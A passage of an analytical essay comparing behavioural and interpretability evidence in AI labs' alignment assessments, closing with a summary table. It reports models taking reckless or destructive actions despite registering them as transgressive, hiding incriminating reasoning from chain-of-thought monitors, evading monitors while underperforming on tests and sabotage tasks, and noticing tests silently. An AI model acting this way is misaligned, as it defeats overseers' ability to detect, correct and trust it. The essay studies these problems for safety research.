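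That judgement concerns a cause inside the model, but the summary supports it with evidence from monitoring. A reader of the transcripts can see that a forbidden shortcut helped with the task, but can't easily tell whether it would also have served some other aim. White-box analyses take up about 5 of the 41 pages on alignment, under the heading "Reliability of this assessment". This placement suggests that Anthropic uses them to check whether the behavioural results can be trusted, which is sensible because these methods cover only part of what a model does.

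In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic reports the best scores so far on its behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The company calls the audit its most comprehensive alignment test. It has also extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the same model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" for Opus 5.

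Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, gives the explanation. Anthropic had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The audit scores improved while the risk rating got worse, and both changes were based on behaviour. Recognising that the incidents called for a higher rating didn't require understanding the models' circuits, but such understanding might help to decide how to respond, because a model that mistakes a real system for part of an exercise needs different training from one that recognises the system is real and carries on.

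Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and Anthropic concluded from interpretability analyses that the model was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. If this is right, the behaviour was not just a failure to recognise the rules. But an active representation of "this is not allowed" might discourage the action too weakly to prevent it, or it might have no effect on the choice. Strengthening the representation would help only in the first case, and a circuit, or at least a well-designed intervention, would help determine which case applies.

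Outside evaluators have mostly addressed other questions. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and it stated that it was not assessing the model's alignment. It had API access, much like the team that failed to find the hidden objective, and tested the model on five tasks over ten business days. API access is often enough to support a claim about ability, although a failure is hard to interpret because the model might not have tried.

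### OpenAI and written reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and says it is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is behavioural. Astra did better than Sol on new tests of whether a model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. The overview cites no feature, probe or circuit in support of the comparison.

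OpenAI also monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This text can reveal plans that the final answer leaves out, although it is an output and therefore not white-box evidence. It has become less reliable because Astra can control what it writes there better than Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could avoid detection while underperforming on tests and sometimes during sabotage tasks.

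A fall in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour when the model has also become harder to monitor, because a flag records only what the monitor detected. To use invented figures, if the monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's violations but only 40 per cent of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags for the same behaviour. However, OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from cases in which it told the model to evade. Astra also did better in other tests, so its behaviour probably did improve.

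Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research led its inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that a lack of transcripts of written reasoning "would have greatly undermined our investigation". He was responding to a report that OpenAI had adopted a technique that would make its models' reasoning less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that the company had used the technique for Astra.

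If models do more of their reasoning in activations and less in text, auditors will need to recover some of it from the activations. OpenAI says its results show the importance of auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought. Probes and written descriptions of activations would both qualify, so this supports white-box evidence in general more than circuits in particular.

### Arguments for safety

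A safety case gives the reasons for thinking a system is safe, which a list of test results does not do by itself. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and draw on the history of such cases in safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) takes up the idea for training, an earlier stage of development.

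Anthropic's alignment assessments similarly argue for low risk through eight numbered claims, which the company updates for each model, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). For Mythos 5.2, it left five claims unchanged. The model's greater ability to act covertly affected a sixth, but not enough to overturn it, and gains in capability weakened the other two. Anthropic held that its conclusions still stood because they had more support than they needed. Mowshowitz likes the format but worries that it will preserve old arguments for too long, since each new model changes them only a little.

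Surplus support has the same limit as layers of defence, because claims that all depend on the model's behaviour in tests may fail together if the model detects that it is being tested. White-box evidence could fail for different reasons, but researchers have not settled how detailed it must be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, treats the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary as open, and warns that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence.

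Only circuit tracing itself, among the cases below, produced conclusions that rest on a circuit.

| Case | Conclusion | Main evidence | What a circuit might have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objective audit | The model tries to score well with reward models | Features, prompts and training data | Little, except in a search for further objectives |
| Persona features | One feature drives much of the misbehaviour that follows narrow training | Features and steering | Confidence that retraining removes the cause |
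| Deception probe | The probe catches 95–99% of deceptive responses in the tests | Linear probe | How far the result extends to deception nobody has labelled |
| Circuit tracing, Claude 3.5 Haiku | The model worked backwards from a user's answer | Circuit for one prompt | Already rests on one |
| Opus 4.6 | The model sometimes registers a test without mentioning it | Written descriptions of activations | Little |
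| Mythos 5 | The model registers that its reckless actions are transgressive | Interpretability analyses | Whether this affects what it does |
| Opus 5.5, alignment | Catastrophic risk from misalignment is low | Behavioural audit and past incidents | The rating, if it revealed an aim that tests had missed |
| Opus 5.5, research ability | The model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | Performance on tasks | Little, unless the model was holding back |
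| GPT-6 Astra | The model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | Behavioural tests and simulated tasks | Whether fewer flags mean less misbehaviour |
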